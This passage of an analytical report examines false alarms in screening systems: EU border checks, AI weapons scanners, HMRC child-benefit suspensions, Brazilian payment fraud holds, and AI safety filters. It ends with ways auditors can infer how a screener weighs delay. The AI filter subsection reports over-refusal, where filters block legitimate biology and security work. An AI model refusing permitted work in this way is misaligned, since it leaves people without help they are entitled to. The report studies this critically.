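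More staff would also solve the problem, but would cost money. To clear those passengers in 36 minutes at 70 seconds each, the airport would need 18 desks instead of 5. In a joint letter published in February 2026 by the airline association IATA (2026), industry groups blamed the delays on a chronic shortage of border staff, unresolved problems with automation, and governments' failure to adopt an app that lets travellers register some details in advance. They predicted waits of four hours or more in July and August.

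Lisbon's experience partly supports the point about staffing. In December 2025, its airport suspended the system for three months after waits reportedly reached seven hours (Euronews, 2026). A surprise inspection by the Commission that month found 14 critical failures in Portugal's border controls, linked to problems including staffing and a lack of equipment (Lusa, 2026). Portugal later announced that 360 police officers would reinforce its airports in July.

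Typical waits were shorter than these extremes. Early reports put the average at 13 minutes when the rules tightened in September (Corry, 2026, *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY*). Passengers waited up to 41 minutes at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris and up to two and a half hours in Prague.

Airports and airlines have reason to publicise the worst hours at the worst airports, both because they lose money when passengers miss flights and because governments would pay for the extra guards. The Commission has the opposite incentive because it championed the system. Hourly waiting times for each border post would be better evidence than either side's examples.

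### What the law requires authorities to count

Article 63(4) of the regulation that created the EES requires eu-LISA, the agency that runs the database, to publish statistics every quarter. The required statistics cover people who overstay, people refused entry and the reasons, people whose permission to stay was revoked or extended, and people exempt from giving fingerprints, but not waiting times.

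The results can be detailed. For the first three months of 2026, eu-LISA (2026) counted 978,940 people exempt from fingerprinting and 10 people refused entry because they wouldn't provide biometric data. But a traveller's record begins at the kiosk or desk, so it doesn't include when that person joined the line, and measuring the wait would require separate data.

Other provisions come closer to requiring this:

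- Article 72 tells the Commission to evaluate the whole system three years after its start, which means October 2028, and then every four years. The evaluation must cover any "disproportionate impact on the flow of traffic" at the border.
- The same article requires countries to supply data for these reports, using indicators chosen in advance by the Commission or eu-LISA. They could choose waiting time, but the article doesn't tell them to.
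- Under the Borders Code, countries must report once a year on any relaxation of checks because of excessive waits. They must also provide enough staff for "an efficient, high and uniform level of control", and count refusals by reason, nationality and type of border.

None of these provisions requires anyone to measure how long travellers wait in line. Other EU rules may require countries to do so, and many airports probably do it for their own purposes.

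The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534* (2025) warned that starting the EES everywhere at once would put passenger flows at risk, and gave countries 180 days to introduce it in stages. Each country had to register 10% of its estimated border crossings by day 30, 35% by day 90, 50% by day 150, and all eligible travellers by day 170. It also had to run biometric checks at at least half of its border posts by day 90 and at all of them by day 150, and to send monthly progress reports. None of the numerical targets covered waiting time, so a country could meet them all with a four-hour line, or fall behind schedule because it registered fewer people to keep its line short.

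### How many refusals did the system add?

The Commission has used the system's counts to describe its success. In February 2026, its spokesperson Markus Lammert called 23 million entries and exits and 12,000 refusals "very good results", according to The Connexion's *EES*, an article about the industry's call for a review. The Local (2026) reported higher totals later that month, and Agence Europe reported the Commission's April 9 figures. All the totals in the table run from October 12, 2025.

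| Announced | Entries and exits | Refusals of entry | People identified as security threats | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 23 million | 12,000 | Not given | The Connexion |
| February 23 | 30 million | 16,000 | Not given | The Local |
| April 9 | 45 million | 24,000 | 600 | Agence Europe |
| April 10 | More than 52 million | More than 27,000 | Almost 700 | PubAffairs Bruxelles |

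The last two rows are a day apart but differ by 7 million crossings, so they probably have different cut-off dates. eu-LISA's own count of refusals is slightly higher, at 28,165 by the end of March 2026 (8,180 in 2025 and 19,985 in the first quarter of 2026).

The figures in all four announcements work out to about 1 refusal for every 1,900 crossings. Border posts were introducing biometric checks throughout this period, and the rate might have risen if those checks had caught many people whom guards would otherwise have missed. The steady rate is only weak evidence that they did not, because the mix of border posts in the data was also changing.

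The reasons for refusal are more informative. The next table groups eu-LISA's figures for January to March 2026 and sets out how a guard could have found each case with the old methods.

| Reason for refusal | Number | How guards could have found it without the EES |
|---|---|---|
| Couldn't justify the purpose or conditions of the stay | 7,202 | By asking questions |
| Had already used up the permitted stay | 4,353 | By adding up the dates on passport stamps |
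| No valid visa, residence permit or travel document | 3,292 | By looking at the documents |
| An alert in a Schengen or national database | 3,047 | By searching those databases, which are separate from the EES |
| Not enough money for the stay | 1,401 | By asking for proof |
| Considered a public threat | 473 | Mostly from police databases and other information |
| False document or visa | 200 | By inspecting the document, though biometrics can help |
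| Refused to give biometric data | 17 | Not applicable, because the requirement is part of the new checks |

About 77% of the refusals are for reasons that don't depend on the new system, although fingerprints may have helped in some of those cases, for example by linking someone travelling under a new name to an old record. The other 23% are for overstaying, using false documents or refusing to give biometric data.

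Even most of the refusals for overstaying may not be due to the EES. During the introductory period, guards still had to stamp every passport, and the law required them to disregard the system's automatic calculation of a person's length of stay because the data were incomplete. The new records could still help when a stamp was missing. A reasonable estimate is therefore that the EES accounted for between almost none and about 25% of that quarter's refusals.

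That share has probably grown since April 10, when the introductory period ended and guards could start relying on the automatic calculation. Overstayers who smudged or hid a stamp should now be easier to detect. Countries were already sending refusal statistics to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, so a researcher could compare refusals per crossing at the same border posts before and after the change.

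The waiting time per additional refusal depends heavily on this share. Suppose that the EES adds an average of 10 minutes to each crossing. With 1 refusal per 1,900 crossings, that is about 320 hours of waiting per refusal. If only 23% of refusals are additional, it is about 1,400 hours per additional refusal, worth about $34,000 at the $25 an hour in the airport study described earlier. The 10 minutes is an assumption, and the official statistics don't include a measurement that could replace it. The calculation also leaves out deterrence and the value of the records to the police.

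### The dispute over suspending checks

The 2025 regulation let countries suspend the EES at a border post when exceptional traffic made the waiting time "excessive", but it didn't define that word. During the introductory period they could stop recording data altogether. After April 10 they could skip only the biometric data, for up to six hours at a time.

This second power was to last 90 days, extended automatically by 60 days if fewer than 80% of the files created during the introductory period contained biometric data. It lasted until September 6, which implies that more than a fifth of the files lacked this data. Many travellers who already had a file therefore still had to give fingerprints or a facial image during the summer.

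On the first day of full operation, the airline association A4E (2026) and the airport association ACI EUROPE jointly reported missed flights and asked for more flexibility. In an open letter on July 1, the industry asked for the power to suspend the system whenever there were more passengers than the border could handle (CAPA, *ACI EUROPE, A4E and IATA call for 'immediate intervention'*).

EU officials replied that a full suspension was "not needed" and "not possible". They argued that the system was a permanent safety requirement, and that switching it off at some border posts would leave travellers stranded at others. They accepted that the system was "not perfect" but counted only 20 "difficult spots" among 1,500 border posts. The EU proposed sending extra staff to those spots, including 50 from its border agency, Frontex.

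People could be stranded if a border post records nothing. A tourist who arrived while the system was off would have no entry record when they left through another airport. Under the Borders Code, authorities may presume that a person without a file has no right to be there, though the person can rebut this with plane tickets or other evidence. A passport stamp would have settled the question during the introductory period, but routine stamping ended with that period.

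This objection doesn't apply to skipping only the biometrics, because guards still record the entry. But skipping them makes it more likely that someone using another person's passport will get through, and it postpones registration to a later crossing. If that crossing is at a quiet time, postponing registration still saves a lot of waiting.

A full suspension might also work if guards went back to stamping. The Borders Code already provides for this when a computer failure prevents guards from storing data electronically, but not when lines are too long. During such a failure, guards write down the traveller's details, stamp the passport, and enter the data later.

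The figure of 20 out of 1,500, or 1.3%, understates the problem because it counts a quiet road crossing the same as a major airport. The EU hasn't published the list, but Corry compiled 20 likely places from official updates, airline warnings and airport data. They include Charles de Gaulle, Schiphol, Lisbon, Brussels, Rome Fiumicino, Málaga and the port of Dover, and almost certainly handle far more than 1.3% of travellers. The delays can also affect people the EES doesn't cover, such as Irish passport holders caught in badly managed lines.

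The Commission's tone softened during July. Lammert maintained that the impact at most EU airports was limited, but Commission President Ursula von der Leyen acknowledged that there was "still quite a lot of work to do" on technical problems, according to PAX News.

### After the September deadline

In July, the French newspaper La Tribune expected the power to suspend checks to continue after the summer, according to The Connexion's *Is the EU set to relax September's strict EES implementation?* (2026). *No more opt-outs for airport queues* (Corry, 2026) reported that nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, had asked for an extension, but that by late August Frontex had confirmed the EU would not renew the power.

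The permanent rules do little to reduce delays. Under Article 9 of the Borders Code, the guard in command can relax checks when waits become excessive, but only if unforeseeable events caused the traffic and all available staff and facilities are already in use. Heavy traffic on a Saturday in August is foreseeable, so it probably doesn't qualify. Even when checks are relaxed, guards still have to enter each traveller's data in the EES, which is the step that made the checks longer.

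The deadline changed less in practice than the law suggested. Rowland (2026) reported in *EES border checks tighten (in theory) today* that Dover had not yet begun the biometric checks required for ferry passengers when the deadline passed. A week later, Corry (2026) reported in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time* that the Commission was letting nine countries delay full enforcement, with no new date.

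This arrangement probably shortened some lines, and it shows that the Commission responds to delay when enough governments complain. But it appears to depend on how much the Commission will tolerate rather than on a published limit on waiting times. Travellers can't tell how long a line must be before guards may skip a step, and governments don't know when the Commission will insist on full checks again.

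In October, ACI EUROPE predicted that the disruption would continue unless the Commission and national governments fixed "structural issues" (CAPA, *No end to Schengen EES disruption*). On December 2, the travel industry was still calling the waits "unacceptable" (Cudahy, 2026, *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*). Autumn is usually quieter than July and August, so if the industry is right, the summer peak can't fully explain the waits.

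## False alarms in weapons scanners, fraud detection and AI safety filters

At airports and borders, a false alarm mostly delays people. Other automated flags can leave a harmless person without income for several weeks or cause a payment to be refused, and at one school in Maryland a false alarm allegedly led police to handcuff four teenagers. Screeners also differ in how much of the harm from false alarms they bear themselves.

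### Weapons scanners

AI weapons scanners let people walk between two panels without emptying their pockets. Sensors detect metal objects, and software checks whether any of them resembles a gun or a knife. If one does, a guard searches the person or the bag. The school, hospital or police force that runs the scanner sets its sensitivity.

In 2024, New York police tested Evolv weapons scanners at 20 subway stations. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans over 30 days, a rate of 4.29%. The scanners found 12 knives, according to amNewYork, which is about 10 false alarms for every knife.

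The scanners found no guns, but that is weak evidence about whether they can detect one. If subway riders carried guns as often as TSA finds them on airline passengers, a group of 2,749 would have 0.02 guns on average. The police statement also left out how long each screening took, how many officers it needed and how many riders refused, so the test can't be used to measure the burden on riders or the police.

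In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of exaggerating what its scanners could do. Evolv had advertised that they would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the complaint, a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022 that was then used to stab a student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

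In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) summarised the allegation that Evolv's scanners failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, and that at higher settings they gave so many false alarms that they lost much of their advantage over metal detectors. Evolv settled the case without admitting wrongdoing.

The delay from a false alarm includes both the search and the wait for it. The best available figure for the search comes from Evolv itself, which reported in a hospital case study that secondary screening took 44 seconds. Evolv's *Spartanburg School District Five Builds a Lasting Partnership* (2026) reports that about 3,100 people enter a South Carolina high school each day, and that 9.3% of them set off an alarm between 6 and 9 a.m.

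If everyone arrives in those three hours and each search takes 44 seconds, the school's roughly 290 alarms lead to 3.5 hours of searching, which requires at least two guards. At a 50% alarm rate, 1,550 alarms would lead to 19 hours of searching, which would require at least seven guards. A school that raised the sensitivity without adding guards would still have students in line after classes began.

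Some hospitals have a stronger case for tolerating false alarms. A scanner in the main lobby of a Philadelphia hospital stopped 123 guns and 72 knives in its first three months, according to WHYY's *Penn Medicine invests $28M in new weapons detection, security tools*. More than 2,500 people a day use that lobby, so the scanner found roughly 1 gun for every 1,900 visits, about 70 times the rate at airports. Most alarms were for harmless things such as umbrellas, and guards quickly let the people carrying them go.

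Counting each of those 123 guns as a prevented shooting would greatly overestimate the scanner's benefit. Some of the owners had licences, and the hospital simply asked them to leave. The same problem affects a two-week hospital trial in Canada. Nova Scotia Health's *NS Health expanding use of AI-powered detection system following successful pilot* reports about 49 "potentially dangerous items" among more than 7,400 people.

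Some false alarms do far more harm than a 44-second delay. *What is Omnilert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes software that scans footage from ordinary security cameras for guns. Omnilert's staff review alerts above a set threshold before passing them to the school, which decides whether to involve the police. On October 20, 2025, the system allegedly flagged a student's bag of Doritos as a gun outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. According to a lawsuit that four students filed in November 2026, police arrived with guns drawn, made them kneel, and handcuffed and searched them, even though the alert had already been cancelled.

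The lawsuit could make the company, the county and school officials pay for that false alarm, but a student who loses a minute at the door every morning is unlikely to sue. Schools pay the guards who carry out searches, which gives them a reason to reduce false alarms, but some remedies shift the work to students. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reports that officials in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, tell students to hold laptops and other frequently flagged items above their heads as they walk through the scanner.

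A Pennsylvania high school that was helping to train a new weapons detector turned it off because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). But when the FTC settlement let 65 school districts leave their Evolv contracts early, only five asked to. The others may have thought the scanners were worth the trouble or had nothing to replace them with. In March 2026, lawmakers in at least three states were considering bills to require weapons detection at every public school. Under such a law, a school could change its equipment but couldn't stop screening.

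### Child benefit and travel records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but some don't report the move. To find them, HMRC asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to compare claimants' names with airline records and identify anyone who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. After a pilot in 2024, HMRC began using the records on a larger scale in August 2025. By the end of October, it had stopped payments to 23,794 people.

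The National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, gives the fullest account in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The airline records showed who had intended to fly, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. They also left out ferries, trains and the land border with Ireland, so a person who flew out and came home another way seemed never to have returned. One family missed its flight because a child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

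HMRC knew that the records couldn't prove where someone lived. In the pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and removed anyone who still had a job in the UK. Those staff weren't available for the larger rollout, and HMRC thought the check was too difficult for the temporary workers who replaced them. It therefore moved the check to the end of the process.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
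|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 34% | 37% |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 13%, before HMRC stopped any payment | 22%, after HMRC had stopped the payment |
| Not yet decided | None | 3% |

In the rollout, HMRC stopped payments to 14,156 people whom it later cleared, 59% of the total. The true share of mistakes may be a little lower, because HMRC began accepting confirmation by phone without documents once the problems became known.

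This system was accurate by the standards of security screening. More than a third of its flags were right, compared with about 1 alarm in 5,300 at the checkpoint in the first section. It caused so much trouble because each false alarm stopped a family's child benefit, which is worth about £40 a week to the average family at 2026 rates. Many families also had to fill in a 14-page form with more than 70 questions and send bank statements and letters from schools and doctors.

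Restoring the payroll check alone would have spared 5,327 people, but HMRC would still have stopped payments to 8,829 eligible people, nearly half of those who remained. HMRC's decision to stop payments before asking for evidence mattered more. It has changed this since March 2026, and claimants now have at least a month to respond before it suspends payments.

A rough calculation suggests that HMRC would have lost little in 2025 by waiting a month before stopping child benefit. An extra month's payments to the 9,010 people it found ineligible would have come to about £1.5 million, some of which it could have tried to recover. Stopping payments first therefore protected about £110 for each eligible person affected. By comparison, HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million.

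HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore payments, but about 1,000 eligible people waited at least two months for a decision. The last suspensions were in October, and HMRC had completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. Some of those still waiting may have been receiving money again by then. HMRC told members of parliament that it had resumed 17,048 payments by the end of December (PublicTechnology, 2026). That is more than the number of people it eventually cleared, so it must have resumed some payments before reaching a final decision.

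The National Audit Office found that HMRC had not adequately considered the effect on claimants. No single senior official was responsible for the scheme, and working-level staff had moved the payroll check without a formal assessment of the risks. HMRC tracked how many claims were wrong and how much money it saved, but had no direct measures or targets for claimants' experience. HMRC said that its staff, not software, made every decision to suspend a payment, but this didn't protect eligible families because the procedure was to suspend first and look at the evidence afterwards.

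HMRC bore a small part of the burden. It handled more than 22,500 phone calls from claimants, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or 23 pence for each eligible person whose payments it stopped. Pressure from the calls, the press and parliament led HMRC to change its procedures within two to four weeks of the problems becoming visible. Its own performance figures alone would have given it little reason to do so.

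### Payments and bank accounts

Banks use similar flags to hold payments and block accounts. Brazil is a useful example because its central bank sets time limits and publishes detailed statistics. Its instant-payment system, Pix, carries about 5.9 billion transfers a month, and the sender's bank can't reverse a transfer once it goes through. The main source here is *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), which describes the rules in detail and presents an open-source simulation of Pix fraud.

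The bank sets the score at which a Pix payment counts as suspicious, and the central bank lets it hold the payment for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. The bank that receives a suspicious payment can block the money for up to 72 hours. If a bank has marked one of its customers for fraud, it must reject all of that customer's Pix payments except refunds, and the mark lasts five years. Since September 2026, customers have had the right to contest a mark and get a decision within seven days. An innocent customer can therefore be unable to use Pix at that bank for a week even if the challenge succeeds.

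According to the central bank's statistics, customers contested 0.030% of transfers as fraudulent in 2025, and institutions accepted claims for 0.0056%, fewer than one in five of those contested. Under rules that took effect in 2026, the receiving bank blocks the money as soon as it gets a fraud notification, before analysing the case. If the acceptance rate is still similar, many of those blocks fall on people who did nothing wrong. The share is hard to estimate, because banks may reject some claims before any block and may also reject some that are genuine.

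Published figures for money laundering cover only the reports that banks file, and leave out every alert that bank staff close without filing one. In the Italian data described earlier, the authorities dismissed between 4% and 21% of these reports. As in Takáts's model, a bank pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

### What happens when half the analysts leave

PixSim shows how a shortage of reviewers affects both fraud and waiting. The simulation scores every payment, and a rule approves it, refuses it, or queues it for human review. Analysts take cases in the order they arrive, and a payment goes through if nobody reaches it before the 30- or 60-minute limit. Thieves typically move stolen money on within about three minutes of receiving it, so a bank has to stop most of the money it hopes to save before the original payment goes through.

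Zeimarani and colleagues compared several rules. A *fixed* rule sends payments above one score for review and automatically refuses those above a higher score. A *queue-aware* rule never refuses payments automatically and raises the score needed for review as the queue grows, much like the best policy for diagnosing people when there is a queue. The table shows the results with the normal review team and with half of it.

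| Rule | Analysts | Reviews that run out of time | Victims' money stopped at the first transfer | Victims' money finally lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 2% | 57% | 12% |
| Fixed | 3 | 77% | 24% | 32% |
| Queue-aware | 6 | 1% | 52% | 22% |
| Queue-aware | 3 | 12% | 40% | 31% |

With no screening, victims lose about 79% of the money. The columns don't add up to 100% because banks recover some money later. The fixed rule is clearly better with six analysts, but with three the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The queue-aware rule appeared better with four analysts in an early set of runs, but ten new runs did not confirm this.

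The timing of shifts matters about as much as the number of analysts. When the normal team's hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of the fixed rule's reviews ran out of time, compared with 2% when the same hours were matched to the flow of payments.

The simulation's measure of harm to customers counts only refused payments, not time on hold, but its other results give a rough estimate of how many legitimate payments were delayed. Over 20 days, six analysts using the fixed rule refused 361 legitimate payments. Analysts in the model are assumed to refuse 3% of the legitimate payments they review, so these six must have reviewed about 12,000, holding and then releasing about 32 for each one they refused.

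With three analysts, wrong refusals by analysts fall to 84, which implies that they reviewed only about 2,800 legitimate payments. The system still flags as many legitimate payments as before, so more than 9,000 are held for the full 30 or 60 minutes and then go through without review. These delays total at least 4,600 hours and do nothing to stop fraud. Including automatic refusals, the number of legitimate payments refused drops from 404 to 127, so customers seem better off after the bank loses half its analysts if only refusals are counted.

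Several of the inputs are assumptions with no public source:

- A typical review takes 6 minutes.
- Analysts catch 55% of scams in which the thief tricks the victim into paying, and 85% of cases in which the thief takes over an account.
- They wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments.
- A wrong refusal does harm worth 50 reais plus 2% of the payment.
- Every bank uses the same rule.

Other inputs come from official data. The model's estimate of the share of contested money that banks recovered in 2025 is fairly close to the actual figure (9.6% against 9.0%), but the model does not reproduce the figures for February to April 2026. The finding that a fixed rule wastes more of its reviews as the team shrinks is probably reliable, because it follows from basic queueing. The exact percentages depend on the assumptions about analysts.

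In the simulation, a poor detector could also do more harm than fraud. When the researchers added a lot of random noise to the scores, the fixed rule refused about 423,000 legitimate payments. By their measure, the total harm was almost eight times all the money victims had at stake, and the best rule was to let every payment through. A bank that looked only at fraud losses would have missed this, because the fixed rule still reduced those losses.

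### Filters on AI models

AI developers use filters to stop their models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and they set the threshold for blocking a request. A user whose request is blocked gets a refusal within seconds and can often turn to another source, so a single false alarm usually does little harm. The harm is greater for biologists and security researchers whose ordinary work resembles what the filter is meant to block, because it may block their requests every day.

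Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in January 2026 that a new version of its filter for requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The version it had described a year earlier raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Almost all ordinary traffic is harmless, so both numbers are close to false-alarm rates.

An average over all users can hide a heavy burden on a few. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 comes from a biologist doing legitimate laboratory work, and that the filter blocks 30% of those requests. Those blocked requests would add only 0.03 percentage points to the overall block rate. A filter could therefore block just 0.05% of all requests and still make the AI system much less useful to biologists. Developers could show whether this is happening by publishing separate rates for biology and security questions.

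AI developers have started to offer vetted access as a remedy. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals verify their identity and then face fewer restrictions on defensive work. As with TSA PreCheck, an attacker who passes the vetting also faces fewer restrictions. The programme also shifts some of the burden of false alarms to researchers, who have to apply and wait for approval. Students, independent researchers and others without a well-known employer will probably find it hardest to qualify.

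### Screeners that can lose customers

Like the bank in Elkan's example, an AI developer loses business if it annoys people so much that they switch to a competitor. HMRC's claimants can't go elsewhere, and a school's students can't easily do so.

The available rates are weak evidence that competition makes screeners more careful to avoid false alarms. Anthropic's filter refuses 0.05% of requests, while the scanners stopped 4.29% of subway riders and 9.3% of people arriving at the South Carolina school. But reading text and detecting metal are different problems, and a missed threat does different harm in each place.

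Comparing Evolv's customers would be a better test. The company sells scanners to stadiums, where fans can stay home, and to schools, where students have to attend. If the risk of losing customers makes screeners more careful to avoid delays, stadiums should choose less sensitive settings than schools or hire more guards for the same number of visitors. Evolv's scanners record how often they raise an alarm, so the company probably already has the data for this comparison.

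## How to tell that delay has been given no weight

An auditor can ask a screening system's operator whether the loss function includes delay, but some operators never wrote the function down and others won't release it. The auditor then has to infer the answer from whom the system stops, what the inspections find, how the stops change as the line grows, and what the records contain.

### The false-alarm cost that a threshold implies

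The rule in the first section turns costs into a threshold, and an auditor can run it in reverse. If the system stops people whose probability of being a threat exceeds *t*, that threshold is the best one only if the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm equals

$$R = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

In the running example, a threshold of 1 in 5 million gives an *implied cost ratio* of about 5 million, which means a miss is treated as about 5 million times as costly as a false alarm. If a miss costs $10 million, the implied cost of a false alarm is $2. The staff cost of one inspection is already $2, so the delay has been valued at zero.

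| Threshold in use | Implied cost of a false alarm | What that amount would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 million | $2 | Staff time |
| 1 in 830,000 | $12 | Staff time and the stopped person's 12 minutes |
| 1 in 240,000 | $42 | The same, plus the delay imposed on others at 15 flags an hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,002 | Staff time and everyone's delay at 19 flags an hour |

The auditor needs a source other than the screener's decisions for the $10 million figure, because those decisions reveal only the ratio of the cost of a false alarm to the cost of a miss. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that a table of four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth, reduces to a single number. A threshold of 1 in 5 million fits a $2 false alarm and a $10 million miss, but also a $42 false alarm and a $210 million miss. A screener could therefore claim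 that it counts delay in full and considers misses 21 times worse than the auditor does. To prevent this, the auditor should set the cost of a miss before looking at the threshold, preferably using a figure the screener has already published.

Poor calibration can make a screener that weighs costs reasonably look careless. Suppose it decides that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm and sets the threshold at 1%, but its engineers trained the detector on data in which half the people were carriers. At a checkpoint with 10 carriers per million people, that detector overstates the odds of a threat about 100,000-fold, so a score of 1% means a real probability of about 1 in 10 million. The implied cost of a false alarm is then $1, less than the cost of the staff time. The screener needs to correct its probabilities and can leave its costs unchanged.

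A staffing limit can make it look as though a screener has weighed delay or ignored it, when the threshold only reflects the number of inspectors. If a screener has one inspector and adjusts the threshold until the system flags 19 people an hour, the threshold depends on how suspicious the nineteenth person looks. It might come out at 1 in 10,000, as though the screener had counted every minute of delay. If a second inspector joins and the screener flags enough people to keep both busy, the threshold falls, as though the screener had stopped caring about delay. The auditor should find out who chose the threshold and whether it changed with the number of inspectors.

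### Recovering the ratio from decisions

An auditor who doesn't know the threshold can estimate it from a list of probabilities and decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for AI models that diagnose patients, using a method economists developed to study consumers' choices. For a system that either stops people or lets them pass, the method assumes that

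$$\Pr(\text{stop}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(pM-(1-p)F)/\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of a threat, *M* and *F* are the losses from a miss and a false alarm, and β measures how erratic the decisions are. The chance of stopping someone is 50% at the threshold, where the two expected losses are equal. The researchers look for the values of *M* and *F* that make the observed decisions most likely.

The study's models could also defer a decision, and the method gives deferral its own weight relative to a false positive. An auditor could use the same method on a bank that approves, refuses or holds payments, to estimate how much weight the bank's decisions implicitly give to the harm of a hold. All the AI models in the study struggled to describe the loss function that best explained their own decisions, which is a reason to examine behaviour as well as stated objectives.

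*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to emergency triage. In an earlier test, the consumer service ChatGPT Health had sent only 48% of emergencies to hospital, and about 10% of other cases. The researchers gave 1,248 variants of written cases to 18 configurations of AI models. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, separately, for a decision.

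When the models weren't told how to weigh the errors, their implied ratios ranged from moderate to strong priority for avoiding missed emergencies. When the researchers told the small model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health to treat a missed emergency as 5 or 10 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no more unnecessary referrals. The lack of a stated weighting therefore probably explains many of the missed emergencies, but not all of them, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than the small model's probabilities should have allowed at the same false-alarm rate.

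Most of the models also gave poorly calibrated probabilities. An implied ratio compares a model's decisions with its own probabilities, so a model that underestimates every risk can seem to put safety first while still sending home many patients with emergencies. The models were tested on written cases, not real patients.

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* estimates how radiologists weigh missed cases against false diagnoses, using real decisions by 3,199 radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumonia at US veterans' hospitals. The average radiologist treated a missed case as 6.71 times as bad as a false diagnosis, which implies diagnosing pneumonia when its probability exceeds about 13%. The ratio was 5.60 at the 10th percentile of radiologists and 7.91 at the 90th.

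The radiologists' results differed much more than their ratios. Moving patients from a radiologist with a low miss rate (10th percentile) to one with a high miss rate (90th percentile) would raise their chance of leaving with undetected pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%. Radiologists who diagnosed more people also missed more cases. If they had differed only in their thresholds, more diagnoses would have meant fewer misses, so they must also have differed in skill. An auditor who compared two checkpoints by flag rate alone could conclude that the operators of one cared less about people's time, when in fact its detector was worse.

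Another way is to work out what a screener would have to believe to prefer its present system to an alternative. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) did this for a US tool that scores the risk of releasing people before trial. For new violent crime, judges alone did better than the tool alone if a false positive is at least 0.35 times as bad as a false negative. A court that relied on the tool alone would have to consider a false positive less than 0.35 times as bad.

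The same reasoning applies to the screener in the first section that counted only staff time and so inspected the 950,000 people who hadn't set off the detector. The expected loss averted by these inspections exceeded their staff costs by $3.1 million, or about $3.30 for each person's 12 minutes, so the policy makes sense only if people's time is worth less than about $16 an hour. That is slightly below the lowest value in the airport studies, $17 for leisure travellers. The $16 figure also doesn't include the delay each inspection causes to others.

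A high ratio alone does not show that delay was given no weight. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, a survey on CT scans for bowel cancer, found that patients and professionals would on average accept 2,250 extra false positives to find one more cancer, but only 6 to find one more polyp. A similar survey of travellers would give auditors a ratio to compare with the implied one. Travellers might accept fewer false alarms than patients, because a patient's test could save that patient's life, while screening a traveller mostly protects other people.

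### What inspections find just above the threshold

Auditors can also check how often inspectors found a carrier among the people who scored just above the threshold. If the screener counts delay as well as staff time, these people should be just likely enough to be carriers to justify the stop. In the running example, at 15 flags an hour, about 1 in 240,000 of them should be a carrier. A rate of 1 in 5 million would suggest that the screener counted only staff time. This check works even if the scores are badly calibrated, as long as a higher score still means a higher risk.

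The idea comes from research on discrimination. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) recounts that the economist Gary Becker proposed the *outcome test*, which compares how often decisions about different groups succeed rather than how often each group is selected. For example, if police searches of one group find contraband less often, officers may be searching that group on weaker evidence.

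The outcome test has a well-known flaw, called *infra-marginality*, because it uses the average success rate to judge decisions about borderline cases. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) gives an example in which white drivers have either a 5% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 5% or a 50% chance. If officers search everyone whose chance is above 10%, they treat both groups alike. But 75% of searches of white drivers succeed and only 50% of searches of black drivers do, so the test wrongly indicates bias against black drivers.

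Averages can also hide that a screener gave delay no weight. The screener that inspected all 1,000,000 people at the checkpoint found 10 carriers, an average of 1 in 100,000, which is more than eight times the yield needed to justify a $12 false alarm. But among the 950,000 people who hadn't set off the detector, the yield was only 1 in 1.9 million, so 95% of the inspections cost more than they were worth.

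Street stops in New York show how far the yield of extra checks can fall below the average. According to the civil liberties group NYCLU (2019), police made 593 stops for every gun they recovered between 2003 and 2013. But they made 372,060 more stops in 2012 than in 2003 and recovered only 96 more guns, about one for every 3,900 extra stops. Fewer people may have carried guns by 2012, perhaps because of the stops, so the second figure is only a rough measure of what extra stops yield.

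Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, got closer to the margin by estimating the chance that each stop would find a weapon. They trained a statistical model on about 300,000 stops for suspected weapon possession in 2009 and 2010, using only what officers could have known beforehand, such as the place, the time and the reason for suspicion. They applied it to 288,158 stops from the next two years. In 43% of these, the estimated chance of finding a weapon was 1% or less.

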